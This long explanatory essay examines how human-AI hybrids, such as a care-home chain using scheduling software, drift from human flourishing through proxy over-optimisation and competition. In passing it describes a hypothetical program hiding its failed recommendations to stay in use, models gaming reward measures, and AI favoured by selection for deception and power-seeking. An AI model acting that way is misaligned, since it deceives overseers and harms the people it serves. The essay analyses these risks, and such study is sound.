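# How human-AI hybrid systems could come to pursue goals that diverge from human flourishing, and what would count as evidence of it

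## What is a human-AI hybrid system, and how can it have a goal?

A human-AI hybrid system consists of a person, team or organisation and the artificial intelligence (AI) they make decisions with, so that neither the people nor the AI alone accounts for what the system does. These systems are now common. People draft letters with chatbots, doctors read scans alongside image-recognition software, and managers approve prices, rotas and credit limits that a program has proposed. The worry is that a hybrid could settle into producing outcomes that are bad for people, even though nobody in it wanted them and the software alone has no such aim. To judge this worry, we first need to establish whether it makes sense to say that a mixture of people and programs has a goal.

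Hybrids come in roughly three sizes. The smallest is the augmented individual, one person who uses an AI system to help them think. For example, a tenant asks an AI assistant how to answer her landlord, takes its advice on tone and on what to demand, and sends a letter she would not have written alone. The next is the human-AI team, a handful of people who share a task with software. In an ambulance control room, for example, a program ranks the calls and the dispatchers send out the crews. The largest is the organisation that relies on both people and AI, such as a company with forty care homes for elderly people. Each week, its scheduling software produces a draft rota for every home, which the home's manager approves or changes. Head office judges the manager on her budget, and the software's supplier updates the program using the rotas that managers accepted.

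A firm is a hybrid when its people and its software both substantially shape what it does, so using a computer is not enough. The firm would not be a hybrid if the managers wrote the rotas themselves and the program only printed them, because the people would then determine everything in the rotas. It also would not be one if the managers approved every rota unread, since the program would determine nearly everything. There is no sharp boundary between a hybrid and either of these cases.

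### Goals that no member holds

The usual way to make sense of a care-home company having a goal over and above the goals of its staff comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which describes different ways of predicting what a thing will do. Physics is sometimes enough, but it can be easier to rely on the thing's design. For example, an alarm clock will ring at the set time whether a spring or a battery drives it. Where neither method is practical, the predictor can take what Dennett called the intentional stance. This means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want, and expecting it to act on those wants in the light of those beliefs. People predict one another this way all the time, and the method also works on a chess computer and, in a very limited way, on a thermostat.

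Dennett considered the objection that the intentional stance works on everything, even the lectern in his lecture room. If the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, it should stay put, and it does. He answered that this story adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing, and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit. With people, animals and computers, however, the stance is often the only practical method. Dennett added that anyone may adopt or decline the stance, but whether its predictions succeed is an objective matter.

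Another of his thought experiments applies well to organisations. Martians with a perfect knowledge of physics could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that countless other finger movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A company can show a similar pattern. One manager cuts agency shifts, another lengthens night shifts, a third leaves and her successor makes a different change, yet the staffing cost per resident stays much the same. A system's as-if goal is the outcome it reliably moves towards when circumstances change, whatever anyone in it intends or feels.

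A group's as-if goal can differ from the goals of every member, including the people at the top. This is a result in the theory of group agency, which Christian List and Philip Pettit set out in a 2011 book and which *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) summarizes and extends to machines. On this account, an agent represents how things are, has preferences about how they should be, and can act on the two together. Firms, courts and states can meet all three conditions. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment cannot, and List considers even workers on strike to be individuals acting jointly rather than a group agent. Formal work on voting shows that a group cannot in general keep its views consistent if it settles each question by counting its members' opinions on that question alone. In extreme cases, the group ends up with an attitude that none of its members shares.

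Suppose the company's three directors agree to cut night staff if and only if three things are true: residents need little help at night, the software's forecasts are reliable, and the money is needed elsewhere. Each director doubts a different one of the three and accepts the other two. Every condition therefore passes by two votes to one, and the company cuts its night staff, even though each director would say the cut is unjustified. The same mismatch between the board's decision and its members' views can arise when a program's output replaces some of the votes, as it would if the board let the supplier's accuracy report settle the question about forecasts.

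List even calls group agents a special case of artificial intelligence, with social hardware instead of a robot's electronics. He expects the lines between biological, electronic and social hardware to blur, partly because of "technologically augmented social systems". But most of his argument compares groups of people with machines that run on their own, and he sets aside hybrids such as remotely piloted drones. People make up a group agent, whereas they only cause an AI system to exist and to behave as it does. Hybrids are awkward because they can involve both relations. In the care-home company, the managers are part of the system, while the supplier's engineers only shaped one component. Philosophers are still working out what follows from this. David Storrs-Fox opened the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* workshop in July 2025 with a talk on whether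 a mixed human-AI group agent can be blameworthy.

### Changing the circumstances

We can test for an as-if goal by changing the circumstances and seeing which outcome the system still steers towards. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalises this idea by defining an agent as a system that would change how it behaves if its actions came to have different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. By contrast, a firm that learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably set a different price.

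Their smallest worked case is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. Now move the cheese, so that *q* = 0.1. The two numbers swap, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn of the move goes left. Make the ice so slippery that *p* falls below one half, and the better choice flips again. An observer who sees only that the mouse usually goes right might conclude that it likes the right-hand side. The changes show that it is after cheese.

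A second step separates goals from means. The experimenter breaks the link between a candidate outcome and its consequences, then checks whether the behaviour still responds to that outcome. Suppose the care-home company keeps cutting its agency shifts. To test whether using fewer agency workers is itself the goal, the experimenter could have the local council refund every agency shift in full, so that cutting them no longer saves money. If the company then stops cutting shifts, using fewer agency workers was a means, and cutting costs is closer to the goal.

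Two of Kenton and colleagues' cases, the thermostat and trained AI, apply to hybrids with little change. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, its thermostat would go on switching as before, so the thermostat fails the test by itself. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the wiring. Similarly, for most trained AI, the training process adapts but the finished product, whose behaviour is fixed, generally does not. The scheduling software may also stay fixed for months while the company around it adapts, because managers override it, head office rewrites the budgets and the supplier retrains the model. People can therefore do much of the steering in a hybrid even when the program makes most of the choices.

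The other case is a common design for AI that learns from rewards. One part, the critic, estimates how much reward each action would bring, and its only objective is accuracy. The other part, the actor, acts on those estimates. Neither has the reward as its objective, yet together they increase it. Kenton and colleagues point out that a reasonable-looking diagram, with only the critic drawn as an agent, would lead an analyst to conclude wrongly that the system is not trying to influence the reward. A coarser diagram that treats the pair as one agent avoids this mistake. Something similar could happen with a program whose makers scored it only on how well it forecasts the cost of a rota, and a manager who always takes the first rota on a list sorted by cost, lowest first. Together they would drive costs down, and inspecting either one alone might not reveal it.

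The goal this method identifies depends on which variables the investigator includes. If the model of the care-home company leaves out profit, staffing cost will look like the final goal when it may be a means to profit. When a person and a robot share one objective, the method also assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues consider a mistake and hope to fix. The mistake is fairly harmless for working out what a hybrid pursues, since two agents with the same objective pursue the same outcome as one agent would. Some systems contain no agent at all, and the method can also give that result. Many organisations may simply be muddled, with no outcome that they reliably restore.

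### Flourishing, alignment and divergence

Whether an as-if goal is bad for people depends on what is good for them. In *On the promotion of human flourishing*, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele (2017) describes flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good. He proposes five domains that almost any view of the good life would include: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. Each is an end in itself, and nearly everyone wants it. He adds financial and material stability because the other five are unlikely to last without it. He argues that satisfaction alone is not an adequate measure, because a person can feel satisfied and yet be depraved, friendless or wholly dependent on narcotics. Similarly, a resident whom staff keep mildly sedated might rate her care home highly.

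VanderWeele's survey measure adds up the domain scores with equal weight, which he concedes is partly arbitrary. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, put more emphasis on who should set the weights. They want AI to support flourishing actively, but in a way that is plural, sensitive to context and defined by the people concerned. They distinguish guidance a person has consented to from goals that others define or enforce on her behalf, and they consider it paternalistic for a system to pursue someone's wellbeing by a standard she never accepted, even a decent one. This adds agency to the goods that VanderWeele names. Flourishing, then, means a life going well in several respects at once, such as health, relationships, meaning, agency and material security, with the person herself having a large say in how they trade off.

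Alignment is the degree to which a system's as-if goal includes the interests of the people it exists to serve. Divergence occurs when a hybrid's as-if goal departs from the flourishing of the people it affects. The two groups can differ. A care-home company that reliably earns a return may be well aligned with its owners but still diverge from the flourishing of its residents and carers.

Divergence does not require any pull towards harm. If the company steers towards low staffing costs, a resident's friendship with a particular carer just has no bearing on what it does. The telling moment comes when residents' lives get worse while costs stay low, and nothing in the company moves to put that right. (Whether a resident who has grown used to the new regime, and now says she prefers it, has lost anything is a separate and harder dispute.)

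### Misuse, bad AI and plain error

Suppose that over two years the care-home company's rotas break up into short shifts. Residents see a different carer each morning and get up when the shift pattern allows. No director asked for this, the managers dislike it, and the program contains nothing about friendship or when residents get up. When agency rates rise, the company lengthens its night shifts. An inspector demands more staff hours, and the company fills them with the least qualified people the rules permit. After each disturbance, the cost per resident drifts back down and the time for conversation shrinks a little further. This is a case of divergence, and replacing one manager would probably not end it. Switching to a rival's program would probably not end it either if head office judged the managers as before and the new supplier learned from the rotas they accepted.

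Three other situations could look exactly the same to a resident. In one, a regional manager wants the residents on low fees to leave, so he deliberately sets the software to keep their wing short of staff. This is misuse, because the goal is his and the software is his tool. The shortage ends when he leaves. Laukkonen and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment in their catalogue of safety problems, where "misaligned optimization" has a different heading from help with weapons or fraud.

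The problem could also be that the AI program has a bad goal of its own. Suppose that in training it developed a tendency to keep its own recommendations in use, and that it now hides the shifts on which they failed. The managers want good care and would act on accurate figures. The same behaviour would occur at any other company that installed the program, and would stop at this one once the managers switched it off.

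The software might also have the date of a public holiday wrong, leaving every home short of carers for a day. Somebody notices, the supplier corrects the calendar, and nothing in the system acts to bring the shortage back, because it was an error and not something the system was steering towards. Bad management can be just as aimless and far more deadly. List recalls the Herald of Free Enterprise, the passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987 with the loss of almost two hundred lives. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed fitting. The company plainly had no as-if goal of sinking ferries. Its sloppiness may have served some other outcome that it did steer towards, but one could learn that only from how it behaved when circumstances changed.

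Real cases will often mix these. The most interesting mixture occurs when the company corrects mistakes selectively. Suppose it takes less than a fortnight to correct a mistake that raises the wage bill, but leaves one that lowers the bill uncorrected for two years. Each mistake was innocent, but the pattern of corrections is not random. Such a pattern can be evidence of divergence even when each error looks like an accident, though testing for it takes more care than one example can show.

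### Is the goal only a metaphor?

Many readers will feel that all this is a manner of speaking. In the example List uses to state the objection, saying that Microsoft intends to raise its profits is shorthand for saying that its managers, board members or shareholders intend it. Philosophers still raise this doubt. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals: Do Groups Really Exist?*, contrasts List and Pettit's group agents with an evolutionary account, based on psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, of how individuals come to synchronise their intentions.

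List replies that economists and students of international relations cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and that if we cannot explain something without a property, we have provisional reason to think the property is real. A sceptic can fairly dispute the first claim. Perhaps a detailed enough account of each manager's incentives, each director's vote and each line of the program would explain the short shifts without mentioning a company goal.

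Perhaps it would, but the case for taking divergence seriously does not depend on the answer. List holds that success in interpreting something as an agent is only evidence that it is one, while for Dennett any system that the intentional stance reliably predicts is a believer in the full sense. We can say this company has an as-if goal without accepting either view, provided it predictably returns to low staffing costs when disturbed, at the expense of its residents' companionship and sleep. Residents would then have a problem whichever theory of group minds is right.

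The sceptic is right, however, that talk of a system's goals must not excuse the people involved. On List's account, those who knowingly carried out a decision, authorised it or designed the structure behind it can each bear responsibility, and "the system did it" is no defence for a director who signed the budget rules. The sceptic is also right that, as with Dennett's lectern, a goal read into the company's record after the fact explains nothing. Anyone who claims that the company steers towards low cost should therefore say beforehand what it will do. Suppose the regulator raises the minimum number of staff next spring. If the claim is right, the company will comply by hiring the cheapest grade of carer the rules allow. If it instead hires experienced nurses and lets the cost per resident rise, the claim is wrong.

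## Why does pushing harder on a measure damage what it leaves out?

The care-home company could end up with its short shifts without anyone there wishing residents harm. Head office needed a way to judge its managers, and it could measure staffing costs far more easily than friendships between residents and carers. Low staffing cost became a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the company is supposed to deliver. Every large organisation relies on proxies, and many work well for years. Proxies cause more trouble as optimisation pressure increases, which is how strongly a process searches for and keeps whatever scores higher on its measure.

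The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. People now usually quote a broader version of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits this wording to Marilyn Strathern and applies it to the tests developers use to compare AI models. A test score tracks ability until developers train a model on data that includes the questions, or tune it to please the people who rate it. After that, the score increasingly reflects the tuning.

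### Four ways a measure fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind such failures: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These mechanisms often occur together.

Regressional failure comes from error in the measure. Suppose a recruitment program scores 500 applicants for a carer's job, and the manager interviews the top five. Each score is the applicant's real ability plus some error, so the top scorers tend to be both good and lucky. If ability and error both follow a bell curve and vary by the same amount, an applicant who scores two points above average will typically be only one point above average in ability. The manager still does better by interviewing high scorers than low ones. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this hardly seems to be what the original law was about. The objection is fair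 if the concern is damage, and not just applicants who are less able than their scores suggest.

In the extremal case, a measure that works in ordinary conditions fails far outside them. For example, a physiotherapist and an app set walking targets for patients recovering from knee surgery. In the app's data, patients who walked more healed faster, but none walked more than 6,000 steps a day. The app proposes 15,000 for a new patient, the physiotherapist agrees, and the patient's knee swells.

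Causal failure happens when the measure and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other. For example, a school's software finds that pupils who often log in to a revision site get better marks, mainly because keen pupils do both. When teachers follow the software's advice and make daily logins compulsory, logins rise but marks stay the same.

The adversarial variant involves other people with their own aims. An insurer's staff and software approve claims more readily when a doctor's notes contain certain details, so clinics start using chatbots to put those details in every note. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this to Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will corrupt it. They also cite the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story from colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras, so people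 bred cobras and killed them for the payment.

Whether a flawed measure becomes useless or harmful can depend on how common its extreme errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure *M* that equals the goal *G* plus an error. When the error follows a bell curve, Goodhart's law holds only very weakly. But if huge errors are common enough relative to huge merits (formally, if the error has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's), then among the top-scoring options a higher score goes with a worse result. When huge merits are more common than huge errors, further optimisation keeps helping, a case that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes as "benign".

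### Ten hours of care

A measure can also do damage when it contains no error. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a measure that correctly counts some of the things people value and omits the rest.

For a small example, take a carer who works a ten-hour shift. She spends *y* hours on tasks that the company's software records, such as washing, meals and medication. The other *c* hours go on care that it does not record, such as sitting with a resident who is frightened. So *y* + *c* = 10. Suppose that the true value of the shift to residents is

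ln *y* + ln *c*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra hour of either kind then adds less than the hour before. The company's measure is *y* alone, and its managers and software keep finding ways to raise it.

| Measured output *y* | Unmeasured care *c* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |

The measure rises on every line, but the true value peaks at an even split and then falls. It rises at first because the shift began with too little measured work. At *y* = 2, moving a little time into recorded tasks adds value at a rate of 1/2 per hour and loses only 1/8 per hour through reduced care. At *y* = 9, the same move adds 1/9 and loses 1. If head office reviewed the policy at *y* = 5, it would find higher output and happier residents, and would have good reason to think the target worked. But by *y*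 = 8, continuing to pursue that target has erased the whole gain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general model has the same ingredients. A person values several goods and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one good means less of another. The person gives a machine a measure that covers only some of the goods, and the machine keeps raising its score on that measure until it can raise it no further.

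The first result is that if this process settles, every omitted good ends up at its minimum, because as long as any more could be removed, the machine could convert it into something measured. That minimum need not be disastrous. For example, if a regulator required two hours of unrecorded care per shift, our carer would stop at *y* = 8, where residents are no worse off than at the start.

The more worrying result is that, under two conditions, optimising the incomplete measure will eventually push the person's wellbeing below any given level, however low. First, at least one omitted good must have enough room to fall. Second, loosely speaking, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. When the second condition holds, diminishing returns are usually the reason. The result applies whichever goods the person chose to measure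 and whatever method the machine uses. In the ten-hour example, the value falls without limit as *c* approaches zero.

The paper's example is a content feed with four goods: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Total value is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can add up to no more than 100. An even split gives each good a score of 5, for a total of 20. If the feed maximizes two goods and leaves the others at zero, the total is only about 14. Whichever two the designers measure, total value first rises and then falls as the feed pushes those two higher.

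This theorem assumes an idealised optimiser that never tires and that nobody interrupts. Under those assumptions, optimising an incomplete measure is enough to cause harm, even if the measure is accurate and was chosen in good faith. The theorem doesn't show how far this process has gone in any real organisation.

### The curve in AI training

Researchers can observe the rise and fall directly in AI training. Developers often train a chatbot to give answers that score highly on a reward model, a second program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much of this optimisation a model can undergo before quality suffers. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained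 smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning, which gradually adjusts the model towards answers that score well, or best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on climbing. Let *d* stand for how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start (the square root of a standard statistical distance, the KL divergence). With best-of-*n*, the gold score followed

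*d*(α − β*d*),

where α reflects the early gain and β the later damage. Quality therefore peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it began at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log *d* in place of the second *d*. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. Since regressional error alone could not make the gold score fall, they put most of the decline down to the extremal variant: optimisation had carried the answers outside the range on which the proxy had learned.

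Their experiment did not measure the gap between what people approve of and what is good for them. The gold model stood in for human labellers, who may choose an answer that only looks good. Audience votes and user ratings are also proxies, since a user can give top marks to a chat that weakened her judgement.

Newer training methods have not removed the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same pattern in methods that train a model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. By 2026, many developers were using rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a program uses to grade each answer. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained this way on medical questions. Its true score, measured on unfamiliar health questions, rose for about 240 training steps to a peak of 31.2%, then fell to roughly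 28% while its rubric score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model to answer legal questions. After training, the model got 141 of 320 test questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got only 4 right that it had previously missed. Meanwhile, its answers grew longer, cited more authorities and used more legal jargon. A score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost the maximum. A client who judged the model by its style would have thought it had improved.

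These legal results show no early improvement. In a smaller test during training, accuracy was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, explains why optimising a flawed measure can produce differently shaped curves. Quality can improve throughout, rise and then fall, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on whether the measure's errors favour the answers that the optimiser can reach. A measure that is wrong by the same amount for every answer still ranks them perfectly and does no harm. The ten-hour curve is therefore typical under certain assumptions, and expecting it in a particular company depends on checking that they hold there.

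More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a much larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of their theory, 500 times as much data raises that improvement by only about 40%. They did not test this with human preferences, and they selected or reweighted answers a model had already produced instead of training the model. If the result also holds in those settings, developers can safely increase optimisation pressure only very slowly as they gather more feedback.

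### What AI adds to an old problem

Organisations chased proxies long before they had computers, but AI changes, among other things, how many options they can compare. A manager who compares three draft rotas by cost is unlikely to come across the one that saves money by leaving nobody free to sit with a dying resident, but a program that compares a million will find it if it exists and rank it first.

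Wider search can cause sudden changes as well as gradual ones. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents on nine faulty measures in four simulated environments, including road traffic. In some cases, once the agent became capable enough, its behaviour changed abruptly and its true score dropped. But Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, although they compared only two sizes. Both findings could hold if extra capability does damage mainly when it gives a system a new kind of option, such as a loophole that weaker systems could not find.

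AI also speeds up the pursuit of a measure and spreads the results more widely. An unhappy resident may take months to complain, and an inspector may visit once a year, while the company's software produces a new rota every week for all forty homes. Wahi describes a commercial system in which a change to an AI program's written instructions raised its pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions had adopted vocabulary the judge rewarded, and the program became no more precise at identifying defects. Because such instructions are reused, one bad edit can affect every answer that follows.

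A third possible change is that AI removes the check provided by human reluctance. When head office tells a manager to cut the night shift, she may delay, keep an extra carer on and blame the paperwork. Enough delays like this would keep a company well short of the point where pursuing its target does serious harm, without anybody planning it. If a program drafts the cuts and the manager only has to approve them, she has to object openly to resist them, and fewer people may do that.

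This is a hypothesis that none of the experiments above can test, because they involve no managers. It could be wrong, since some managers pursue targets more ruthlessly than any program would, and some may find it easier to overrule software than a colleague. A company could test this by setting a new cost target, having managers write the rotas themselves in some homes and approve the software's drafts in others, and comparing how far unmeasured care falls in each group.

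### When the damage does not follow

The simplest way to avoid the damage is to stop early. In our carer example, the residents do best if the company stops at *y* = 5. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises this idea as "Goldilocks' law": a flawed measure can improve on the present state of affairs if the system pursuing it is sufficiently constrained, even where an unconstrained system would cause a catastrophe. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the company cannot see the true value. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a safe stopping point for cases where we know at least roughly how far the measure might differ from the goal. A cautious organisation that stops there will often give up real benefits, because going slightly further would make things worse for one of the possible true goals but better for most of the others.

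Another solution is to measure more of what matters, but the measure has to be accurate for the options that optimisation selects. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the outcome depends on a proxy's accuracy among the very best answers, not on its average accuracy. A care-quality index that works well for ordinary rotas could therefore still fail on the cheapest ones, which are the ones the software will propose. Richer feedback seems to help. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that learned from an expert's written comments withstood optimisation much better than one that learned only from the expert's numerical scores.

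Adding measures can also backfire. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets a large reward for reaching its real goal but must then wait a long time before it can try again. If the measure gives even a small reward for a stepping stone to that goal, the agent can score more by staying there forever. The company might make the same mistake if it rewarded managers for holding meetings about residents' wellbeing.

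Pushing harder on the measure also does no damage when the measured and unmeasured goods do not compete. Suppose new software does two hours of the carer's paperwork that the company had never counted as part of the ten. The carer can then raise *y* from 2 to 4 and keep *c* at 8, which gives a value of 3.47, better than any split of the original ten hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the machine leaves every unmeasured good as it was, any gain on a suitable measure is a real gain. They concede that this is hard to arrange, because the list of goods to leave alone is long and nobody has written it all down.

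Finally, people can keep correcting the measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can secure steady improvement by targeting the goods that would add the most value if increased slightly, and changing the target as those goods become plentiful. In our example, head office would reward recorded tasks until *y* reached 5 and then stop. This improvement is guaranteed only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not waste resources. A wasteful machine might destroy a great deal of care for a tiny gain in output.

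Evidence from AI training suggests that each correction may not last long. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models*, updating the score-only proxy brought it back into line with the expert, but the model over-optimised the new version within 200 steps every time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round. Correction also depends on what the people doing it can see. If head office looked only at *y*, it could review the carer's hours every month and still let the value of her shifts fall to nothing.

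## How could competition drive human interests out of these systems?

A company can correct a bad measure only if it can afford to. Suppose the directors of the care-home company see that short shifts have harmed residents and pay for longer ones. A rival chain keeps its short shifts, charges families less and uses its surplus to buy more homes. Ten years later, most residents in the county live in the rival's homes, although no manager has become less kind. This is selection, the spread of some variants (firms, models, practices) over others because they gain more resources or because people copy them more. Selection can lead an industry to a result that every firm in it would have rejected at the start.

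### How the argument developed

Bostrom (2004) gave an early version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagined a future in which people can copy their minds into computers and hire mental skills as separate modules. A competitive mind hires one module for its accounts, another to put its thoughts into words, and finally one to manage its life in line with its goals. Each hire makes sense, and minds that use modules gradually displace the less efficient minds that keep doing these tasks themselves. The result could be a rich and technically brilliant society with nobody conscious in it to enjoy the wealth. In a milder scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except drudgery, because play, love and art no longer help anyone to compete. Bostrom thought art might not survive even as a way of showing off ability, because auditors might certify ability more efficiently.

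He described two ways the beings whose lives we value could lose. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might keep their numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. He also saw that a group that expects to lose may give up what it values before any rival arrives. He did not claim that any of this would happen, only that we shouldn't be confident that evolution, having produced minds like ours, will keep producing things we care about.

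Bostrom proposed changing which kinds of minds succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their own faculties. A country that did this alone would fall behind the others, so he concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could carry out such a policy. A singleton might be a world government, or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code.

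*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) argues that the same trap can arise without new technology or a new kind of mind. In any competition for one thing, competitors may be able to gain more of it by sacrificing something else. Those who do so prosper, and the rest must follow or disappear. In the end, everyone's relative position is roughly the same as before, but what they sacrificed is gone. One of the fourteen examples summarised in Zvi's *Moloch Hasn't Won* is a group of fishermen who would all gain if everyone used filters but cannot punish those who don't. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would be almost enough to change the outcome.

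Other writers applied the argument to AI. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, suggested that AI systems with no duty to respect human life and property might defeat those that want to protect people. Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* describes a scenario in which competing companies use AI to automate their management, trade more and more with one another, and eventually use up resources that people need to live, although no single system set out to do harm. Removing one firm would not help, because another would take its place. Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in how fast variants spread, and Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development has all three. He expected competition between companies and between armies to favour AI that deceives people and gathers power.

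### When institutions stop needing people

Competition has coincided with two centuries of rising living standards, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why it hasn't driven out human interests. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and roughly 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Somebody who buys a coffee benefits from the work of farmers, hauliers and baristas, and she can pay for it because other people need her work too.

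Automation weakens both kinds of influence. Workers gain little by striking if their employer can easily replace them, and people with little income cannot do much damage with a boycott. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and it loses some of that reason if taxes on AI profits can fund it instead. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disputes much of the paper but thinks the cultural version of this point is a great one. Cultures have had to keep their members alive and productive, but if nobody needs human labour, cultures that fail to do so can still spread.

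Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why firms would automate even if nobody wanted this result. AI may come to make better and faster decisions than people, and a firm can copy it for the price of the computing. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but owe almost nothing comparable for software. Expectations also favour automation. If the care-home company expects software to write all its rotas within five years, it has little reason to train new managers now, so it will have fewer good managers to compare with the software then.

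Effects in one system can also spread to another, as when firms that profit from replacing people spend some of the profit on influencing law and public opinion. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but direct less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the world is wealthy.

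The American figures show that the economy depends on people, but not that this dependence is why people are treated tolerably. Oil states offer some evidence for that link. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites Michael Ross's 2001 study of oil and democracy for the finding that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. Mohseni adds a model of how much dependence is enough.

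### How far exchange protects people

The model has two parties, humans and AI, who divide one unit of resources. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff is

1 − e^(−*sx*),

where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises *s*. If it reaches 5, people need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.

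The AI's output is its capability, κ, multiplied by its share of resources, as long as people receive enough to sustain the labour and institutions the AI relies on. If they receive less, its output drops to a fraction θ of the full amount. This fraction is the AI's independence, the share of its output that it could still produce if people stopped contributing.

Suppose that κ is 100 and the AI attaches no value to people. If its independence, θ, is 0.5, it can take everything and end up with 50, or leave people a fifth and end up with 80. Both sides gain if it shares. If θ is 0.9, taking everything gives it 90 and sharing still gives it 80, so it does better without people. The largest share it could leave people without losing out is always 1 − θ.

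| Independence θ | AI's output alone | Largest share it could pay | People's payoff at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Exchange can therefore keep people above their old position only while independence is below 0.8, assuming that the share needed to sustain their work is no more than a fifth. Capability doesn't change this limit, because a tenfold rise in κ multiplies the AI's output by ten with or without people. A very capable AI that still needs human technicians could be a safer trading partner than a less capable one that doesn't need people.

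Staying below the limit makes a good deal possible but does not guarantee one. In bargaining theory, each side can count only on what it would have if talks broke down. For people, that may be less than they had before AI existed, because they might lose land or energy to the AI. If a breakdown would cost them half their old payoff, an AI with overwhelming bargaining power need offer them a payoff of only about 0.32, even if it depends on them completely. Mohseni gives an example in which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together, with *s* at 3. A protective deal remains possible until independence reaches two thirds, but people are worse off than before AI once it passes about one third.

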